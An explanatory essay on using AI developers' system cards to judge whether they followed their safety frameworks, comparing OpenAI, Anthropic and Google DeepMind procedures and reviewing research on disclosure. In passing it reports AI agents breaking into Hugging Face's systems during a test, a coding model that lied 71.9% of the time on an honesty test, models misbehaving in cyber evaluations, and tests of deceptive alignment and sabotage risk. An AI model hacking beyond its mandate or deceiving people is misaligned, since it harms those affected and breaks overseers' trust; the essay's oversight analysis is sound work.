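# System cards as evidence of whether AI developers followed their safety frameworks

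## System cards, safety frameworks and the steps a framework requires

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report how it tested the model for safety, what protections it added and what it concluded. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, publish one with nearly every major release, and the longest run to hundreds of pages. Each company has also written a safety framework, a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it must do when a model has them. The framework applies to every model, and the card released with each one is the main public record of what the company did, so outsiders start there when checking whether it followed its framework.

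System cards grew out of an academic proposal. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that anyone releasing a trained model attach a short document on its intended uses and on how well it performs for different groups of people. Their examples were a smile detector and a classifier for toxic comments, and they did not address catastrophic risks. OpenAI broadened the idea with system cards for its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and for GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 card covered the filters, usage rules and monitoring around the model as well as the model itself. Anthropic called its documents "model cards" until early 2025, and Google still uses that name for documents that do the same job. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also published risk reports, which assess its models as a group at a given date.

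### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three "tracked categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A capability is tracked only if it could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools available in 2021.

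Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous capability that trigger required safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known weapon. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can carry out the whole engineering cycle for a weapon without human involvement. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, and Critical if it finds and exploits unknown flaws across many hardened critical systems on its own. In self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One test for Critical is whether the model produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

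OpenAI must have the safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must have them in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

The sequence begins with automated tests. For each one, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold in advance, a score that it treats as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The reliability of a score depends on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer, or that has to work without tools, looks weaker than it is. OpenAI therefore commits to testing at the most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), and with a variant of the model that almost never refuses. It still regards the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. Anthropic (2026) records on its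 policy page that some of its own tests in 2024 lacked even basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

OpenAI staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group then makes the capability determination, the formal conclusion on whether the model reaches a threshold. It can find that the model does, that it does not (a rule-out), or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a model can pass an indicative threshold and still not count as High. Conversely, a developer can make a precautionary determination, treating a model as having reached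 a threshold because it cannot show that the model is below it.

If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI writes a second document, the safeguards report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, the evidence that those protections work, the remaining risk and any known limits of the information. The advisory group decides whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk (the safeguard determination) and recommends for or against deployment. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. Its approval is the sign-off, which a board committee oversees.

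Most of this paperwork stays inside the company. OpenAI promises to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. For "major deployments", it promises to publish only the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each tracked category, its reasons for deploying and, for a model above High, information on safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this. The public-disclosure clause does not oblige OpenAI to publish either report or to issue a system card, though in practice the information appears in one. When a card reports that the advisory group reviewed the evidence, that is an attested claim, which outsiders can only take on the developer's word.

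Two provisions complicate the sequence. OpenAI applies the framework only to deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold not covered by an existing safeguards report, so it may release a modest update based on tests of an earlier or stronger model. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. It must also stay more protective than the rival and publicly acknowledge the change, and outsiders can look for that acknowledgement.

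### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before and after version 3.0

From October 2024 to February 2026, Anthropic followed a similar process, and OpenAI said in its framework that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Most models needed only ASL-2 protections, but models that reached certain thresholds needed the stricter ASL-3. Before a release, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough from the thresholds, and it set out the evidence in a Capability Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, made the decision. If a model was over a threshold, Anthropic also wrote a Safeguards Report, then did a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger protections. Both reports were internal, but Anthropic published overviews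 on a public page.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated May 2025, permitted deployment in two cases: the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or it had crossed one and Anthropic had put ASL-3 in place and done the follow-up assessment. This was close to a strict precondition for deployment, but if Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 immediately, it committed to promptly reducing the interim risk to acceptable levels.

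On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the entire policy that set the threshold.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic gives a different reason, a collective action problem. The old policy committed Anthropic to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Version 3.0 therefore splits the old commitment in two. One column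 of its main table lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others. The next lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

The argument has some force, since risk to the world does depend on every developer. But version 3 removes a test that outsiders used to have. Under version 2, a model over a threshold without the listed safeguards was a visible breach. Under version 3, Anthropic commits to delay only in certain scenarios, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. The April 2026 revision made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause for other reasons.

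The rewrite also replaced model-by-model assessment with periodic assessment. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. Internal experts draft it and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in Anthropic's governance. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being just as risky, the board and the trust must approve it too. The public version is redacted, and since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists.

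System cards are somewhat less important as a result. Anthropic must still publish a risk analysis of a newly deployed model if the model is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed, and it can do so in a system card. But it says it aims to make risk reports more thorough than system cards. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has chapters on matters that a single model's card would not settle, including policy changes since the previous report and the coverage of unreleased models. Checking whether Anthropic followed its framework for a Claude model released after February 2026 therefore requires both the system card and the risk report closest to it in date, which may have been published months apart.

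A system card can appear to contradict a company's other statements. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the automated-research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner's article is a newsletter piece co-credited to a bot, but Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026), citing Gizmodo, gives the same account of the filing. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other a trend, but someone who read only the card would have misunderstood the company's position.

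The other addition is external review. Anthropic must obtain it when a risk report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the report omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the August report's section on automated research in early November, before the filing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether the filing now makes such reviews compulsory, because the rule applies to models that cross the threshold and Anthropic based its determination on future models.

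Alongside the reports, Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it describes as targets for grading itself rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives past goals. One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's protections) at least as good as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic marked it complete in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target.

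### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the third version of its framework, published in September 2025, they cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of machine-learning research. The framework also includes a more exploratory treatment of models that might work against their operators. The company's early warning evaluations use an alert threshold, its version of an indicative threshold, set low enough that a model should reach it before the Critical Capability Level.

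A triggered alert leads to a response plan. For misuse risks, the developers build protections and write a safety case, a structured argument that the protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. General release can happen only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The September 2025 revision extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced levels for machine-learning research, because that use could cause harm without any public release.

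Google DeepMind publishes its results in the model card and, for some models, in a separate Frontier Safety Framework report, as it did for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its safety case, which serves the same purpose as OpenAI's safeguards report, stays internal. In both cases, outsiders see only a summary of the argument that mattered most to the release.

| Step | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
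|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and determine capability | Capabilities Report: internal, main results public | Capability Report: internal, overview public | Risk report: public with redactions; extra public analysis for a much more capable model | Early warning evaluations: summary public |
| Judge safeguards | Safeguards Report: internal, summary public above High | Safeguards Report: internal, overview public | Same risk report | Safety case: internal |
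| Sign off | Advisory group's recommendation and leadership's decision: internal record | Decision by chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer: internal record | Same two officers approve the risk report, then inform board and trust | Governance body's review: internal record |
| Publish with the model | System card | System card | System card | Model card, sometimes a framework report |

### Which version was in force

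Adherence means doing what the framework in force at the time required, in the order and by the people it specified. A card from April 2025 and one from April 2026 may fall under quite different framework texts, even if they are from the same company.

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI beta | First version |
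| May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1 | First version |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Adds Capability and Safeguards Reports; allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2 | Adds a fuller procedure for safeguards before deployment |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds a weapons threshold |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Drops the Low and Medium levels and the persuasion category; tracks self-improvement |
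| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Takes sophisticated insiders out of the scope of ASL-3 security |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3 | Adds harmful manipulation; extends reviews to some internal use |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Replaces the policy; introduces risk reports and the roadmap |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clarifies the automated-research threshold |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Lets the trust request external review and approve the reviewers |
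| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revises the automated-research threshold; requires disclosure of redactions |

A minor update to a safety framework can make important changes to its requirements. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3, and it narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users reaching an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but an outsider who checked Opus 4 against version 2.1 would be using the wrong standard.

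Anthropic has changed the automated-research threshold more than once. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the overall progress of AI capabilities, and the current text gives the arithmetic. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain, then a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down enough to leave the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the same evidence could have supported different determinations in June and in August.

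It is unclear whether version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still applies. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023), lasted sixteen months before *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) announced version 2. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new legal duties, including those under California's SB 53, but kept the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation". In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first drawn up in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following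 Hugging Face Incident* described the change more mildly, as a wish to "evolve" the text.

OpenAI had not rewritten its framework by the time it needed the new version. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it determined in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical, the first of its models to reach this level, and linked to the April 2025 announcement for the framework. The April 2025 text contained two sentences about this situation. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it undertook to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

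OpenAI paused work on Astra in August, and the September post has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, so OpenAI can at least argue that it met the second. The first was only an expectation, and OpenAI appears not to have met it. It is uncertain whether a rewritten framework has since come into force, so the first thing to check in any OpenAI card dated after August 2026 is which version of the framework it cites.

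## What it means to say that a procedure was followed

Saying that a company followed the right version of its framework can mean that it published a system card, that it took the step the framework requires, that it took the step well, or that the model is safe. Any of these claims can be true while the next is false, though people often infer one from the other. A system card supports the earlier claims much better than the later ones.

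### Four claims that come apart

A company can publish a card without taking the step its framework requires. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a framework with an unusually clear rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on MASK. The article comes from the Midas Project, a watchdog group that wants stronger regulation, but the figure comes from xAI's own card for the model. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Unless one accepts that exception, xAI broke its rule by releasing the model.

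The reverse also happens. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that xAI released an earlier model, Grok 4, without a card. That broke a promise to share results, but it didn't show whether xAI had run the tests.

A company can also take a step but do it poorly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case from the system card for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI ran the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the nonprofit SecureBio, in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory protocol. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in a harder format, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%.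 So OpenAI ran the test and disclosed the format, but its results didn't show a real improvement, possibly because the easier version had reached its ceiling. In OpenAI's defence, SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 card came out.

Even a step done well may leave the model unsafe, because the framework may not cover the danger. In July 2025 someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Grok began making frequent antisemitic comments. According to GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, the framework xAI published the following month describes no measures against such changes. xAI could follow that framework perfectly and have the same accident again. A company can also test carefully against a threshold that it has set too high.

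*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between compliance and adequacy. A compliance review checks whether a company does what its framework requires, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough for the risk. How well a company carries out a step can be a matter of compliance or adequacy, depending on the framework's wording. OpenAI's framework commits it to testing at the most capable settings, so making only a weak effort to bring out a model's ability would breach the framework. The framework does not specify an answer format for virology questions, so the o3 result shows that the test was weak but not that OpenAI breached the framework.

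Whether a company followed its framework depends on how well it carried out a step only where the framework sets a standard for that step. It never depends on whether the model is safe. A breach doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, since a company might skip a required test on a harmless model.

### Three kinds of statement

The statements in a system card differ in who could tell if they were false. Outsiders can check some directly, such as a date or a released model's score on a named public test. A particular third party, such as an outside tester, could confirm or deny others. The rest are attested claims, supported only by the developer's word.

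Outsiders can test a released model themselves. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used automated adversarial conversations to test seven models against each of the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe how their models should behave, then compared the results with the developers' own system cards. It found violations in 15.0% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0% for the later Sonnet 4.6. For OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Neither document is a safety framework, but the method would work for any system card statement about how a released model behaves.

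Outsiders cannot always check a test, even when the system card names it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, some on very large computing budgets, and some on settings that the public interface does not offer. Simula found similar practices in cards from OpenAI and Google. In June 2026 a US export-control order also led Anthropic to shut both models down for all users, and outsiders could not rerun any tests while they were offline. For dangerous-capability tests, OpenAI's framework calls for a variant of the model that almost never refuses, which the public cannot use.

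A statement that another party can confirm is stronger evidence than the developer's word alone, even if nobody has confirmed it yet. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that METR's external testing was consistent with one of the company's risk assessments. Anthropic knows that METR could publicly object if this were false.

A developer can also move a statement from one kind to another by showing outside evaluators more about its internal tests. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes how much a company might share, from bare assertions to full reports and transcripts. Evaluators with transcripts can verify a reported result or notice a flawed method, but transcripts of biology tests may contain hazardous information.

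OpenAI's biology assessment of o3 mixes these kinds within one step of its framework. OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the High threshold but that the company's models were "on the cusp" of it.

| Part of the step | What OpenAI disclosed | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the framework in force | Version 2, dated the day before o3's release | Any outsider |
| Run automated tests | Names and scores of several biology tests | Outsiders for public tests; SecureBio for its virology test |
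| Bring out the model's full ability | A partial description of the method | Attested |
| Set indicative thresholds in advance | No concrete result that would have changed the conclusion | Attested |
| Have the advisory group review the evidence and decide | A statement that it did | Attested |
| Publish the results and reasons | The card | Any outsider |

A company's own summary of what changed between versions of its framework is a poor guide to the text in force. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve framework revisions by several developers and found that the developer's account did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. The share falls to 30% if an account gets credit for at least mentioning the type of commitment. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with changed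 text at the same address or under the same version number, so an outsider may need an archived copy to know what the rule was. A language model did the coding behind these figures, and no human other than Zhu checked it independently, but the companies' files are public and anyone can repeat the comparison.

An outsider can check the beginning and end of OpenAI's step fairly well, but has almost nothing except OpenAI's account of the judgements in between. *new website analyzing ai companies model evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about the o3 card. OpenAI said that the first of four biology tests was "reaching saturation", and o3 matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain how it concluded from these results that the model was below High. A reader can therefore be fairly sure that OpenAI ran the tests, but much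 less sure that it drew the right conclusion from them.

### How much a statement should move a reader

A statement in a system card is evidence that a company took a step only to the extent that a company that skipped the step would be less likely to make that statement. If both would make it, the statement doesn't help readers tell whether the step was taken.

Suppose that, before opening a system card, a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the developer took a certain step. The card contains a stock phrase, such as "we evaluated the model in line with our framework", which appears in 95% of cards when the developer took the step and in 60% when it did not. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Out of 100 such releases, the developer took the step in 80, and 76 of those cards have the phrase. It skipped the step in 20, and 12 of those cards have the phrase.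 The phrase therefore appears in 88 cards, and the developer took the step in 76 of those cases, so the reader's confidence should rise only slightly, from 80% to about 86%.

Now suppose the card instead gives a specific result that others could check, such as a score on a named test with the number of questions and the model version. Perhaps 90% of developers that took the step would publish such a result, compared with 20% of those that skipped it. Then 72 truthful cards and 4 misleading ones would contain one, and the reader should be about 95% confident that the developer took the step.

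The reader can do the same calculation with odds by multiplying the starting odds by the ratio of the two percentages. Starting odds of 4 to 1 become about 6.3 to 1 with the stock phrase (95/60 is about 1.6) and 18 to 1 with the specific result (90/20 is 4.5). The strength of the evidence depends only on this ratio, so a phrase that nearly every honest developer uses can still be weak evidence if most dishonest or careless ones use it too.

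The absence of a statement can be stronger evidence than its presence. With these numbers, the stock phrase is missing from 4 cards where the developer took the step and 8 where it did not, so its absence should cut the reader's confidence from 80% to 33%. The absence of the specific result gives the same figure (8 cards against 16). This is a reason to compare a new card with the same company's previous ones. If a sentence that was in every previous card disappears, that is some evidence that the developer skipped the step, whereas the absence of a detail the company has never published is barely evidence at all.

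A second reassuring stock phrase adds almost no evidence beyond the first, because the same people probably wrote both from the same template. If the two phrases were independent, together they would raise the reader's confidence that the procedure was followed to about 91%.

The hard part is estimating how often a developer that skipped the step would make the statement anyway. This should happen less often if somebody could expose the falsehood, employees would notice it, or the law penalises it. Such a developer is also less likely to make a statement that embarrasses it. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations. A company that had copied its previous assessment would have kept "very low". The change is decent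 evidence that someone redid the assessment, though not that "low" is right.

Evidence can also support one claim but not another. The 59% score on the virology test is good evidence that OpenAI ran the test, because it is specific and SecureBio could have contradicted it, but it is no evidence that OpenAI chose a good format for the test.

### What researchers have measured

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, concludes that external assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks "so far remain limited" because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standardised external audits exist. Researchers have instead measured things closely related to compliance.

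The largest such study assesses what companies promise in their frameworks. Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, where the framework does not mention it, to 100%.

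| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
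| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

The median score is 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the low scores are partly due to demanding criteria. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework. It scored Anthropic on version 2.2 of its framework, which Anthropic has since replaced.

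As Stelling and colleagues say, none of these scores measures whether a company keeps its promises. The scores will be too low for a company with good internal practices but a thin document, and too high for one with a detailed document but poor follow-through. The study is still useful for judging adherence, because it shows how much in each framework an outsider could hold a company to. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. A company can hardly breach a commitment to consider something, so the vaguest frameworks are the easiest to follow. A clean record therefore means less under a framework that scores 10% than under one that scores 34%.

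Homewood and colleagues looked at how a reviewer with access to the company could assess compliance. The simplest way is to apply the framework as written. A reviewer could also translate it into a list of specific controls and check each one, or into a set of processes and rate how mature each is. Someone reading a system card can borrow the list of controls. "Test with the best available scaffolds" becomes questions about which scaffolds the company used, who chose them and what the alternatives were, and the reader can see which of these the card leaves unanswered. The most modest kind of review that Homewood and colleagues describe relies only on information about how a company intends to govern itself, such as its public documents and organisation charts. An outsider with a framework and a card has little more than that. Homewood and colleagues add that even senior managers and board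 members may not know whether staff are following the framework.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure conduct by scoring sixteen companies on eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average company scored 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosed adherence, which may be very different from actual adherence, because companies received points only for what they had publicly documented themselves. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose how would score zero, even though there are good security reasons not to disclose it.

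The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a risk assessment section that covers the tests companies have carried out rather than those they have promised. Seven experts graded nine companies on public evidence and survey answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in that section and Meta got a D+, although Meta's framework scores slightly above Google DeepMind's in SaferAI's study. The graders had no inside access either, and each letter grade averages several judgements, so the grades are of little help in deciding whether a company took a particular step for a particular model.

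Most work on the cards themselves examines how well they support their claims. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually do not explain why strong results on dangerous-capability tests should indicate safety. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from a wider set of model cards and evaluation reports, and judged only 26.3% of the safety claims to be well supported.

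Reed and colleagues come closest to an item-by-item check. They compared the cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist by McCaslin and colleagues of what a card should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Two analysts usually scored each test separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies could object. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the criterion in full or in part. No card met the other seven, which included full details of how the company brought out the model's ability and what results would have overturned its conclusion. For these parts of the o3 step, readers have to rely on OpenAI's own account.

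However, STREAM is a reporting standard, so a card can fail it without any breach of the developer's own framework. The Midas Project compares releases with the companies' own frameworks, and Gallagher describes cases involving OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. But the Midas Project investigates suspected violations, so its cases cannot show how often companies comply. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to take one developer's framework, list every step it requires for a release, and check the card against each. Part of the reason is that researchers have mostly studied frameworks and cards separately. SaferAI and Zhu both left cards out of their studies because a card records what a company did at one moment, while a framework records a standing commitment. Researchers who study cards have mostly used their own standards.

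## Which threshold assessments a card reports

Outsiders can fully check one part of adherence, which is whether the card covers every risk category in the developer's framework. They start with the framework version in force on the release date and note, for each category, whether the developer assessed the model, published test results and stated a conclusion in the framework's own terms, such as "High" or "below High". A category missing from the card is a possible breach. Reporting scores without a conclusion is a smaller failing, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether the developer reached one.

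OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 date from September 2026. The Future of Life Institute analyzed Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's card for Grok 4 in November 2025. Samadi (2026) describes newer documents for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on the author's own website.

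| Card | Category | Assessed | Test results given | Conclusion stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Biological and chemical | Yes | Eight current tests, all in biology, and two that OpenAI is retiring | High as a precaution; below Critical |
| | Cybersecurity | Yes | Six benchmarks; attacks on a real browser and operating system | Critical |
| | AI self-improvement | Yes | Five tests | Below High |
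| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Yes | Comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1 | At the threshold |
| | Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Yes | Comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1 | Below the threshold |
| | Automated AI research | Yes | Internal measures of research pace; outside testing | Below the threshold |
| | High-stakes misalignment | Yes | Main argument in the August risk report | Catastrophic risk is low |
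| | Cybersecurity (outside the policy) | Yes | Comparison with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 | No threshold to apply |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Yes | Three public benchmarks; open-ended questions from experts | Below the alert threshold |
| | Cyberattacks | Yes | Several sets of hacking challenges | Above the alert threshold; below the critical level |
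| | Machine-learning research | Yes | Five tasks from one public benchmark | Below the critical level |
| | Deceptive alignment | Yes | Tests of stealth and situational awareness | Below both levels |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | The weapons, cyber and research categories, plus harmful manipulation | Yes | In a separate framework report | Below every critical level |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Chemical and biological | Yes | Scorecards | Probably high risk before safeguards; acceptable after |
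| xAI, Grok 4 | Biological, chemical and cyber | Yes | Six public benchmarks | None |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reached a conclusion in every category. xAI published scores for Grok 4, but the Future of Life Institute found no classification of the model under xAI's framework.

A "yes" in the table can cover less than the category's name suggests. OpenAI prioritises biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results to judge the whole biological and chemical category. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic ran no internal or external chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on chemical risk, but every heading for test results is about biology. Putting biology first is defensible, but a conclusion about chemical weapons then rests mostly on inference.

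### Formal thresholds and monitoring

When a model reaches a formal threshold, the developer must act, as OpenAI had to when it judged Astra Critical in cybersecurity. If a developer only monitors a category, it may run just as many tests, but no result obliges it to act.

For example, version 2 of Anthropic's policy had no formal cyber threshold, so Anthropic could hardly have breached the policy on cyber, whatever the scores were. The card for Claude Opus 4 still covered 58 hacking challenges in five areas, as well as three simulated networks and a public set of 39 more challenges. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute rated this reporting as highly detailed and noted the missing threshold.

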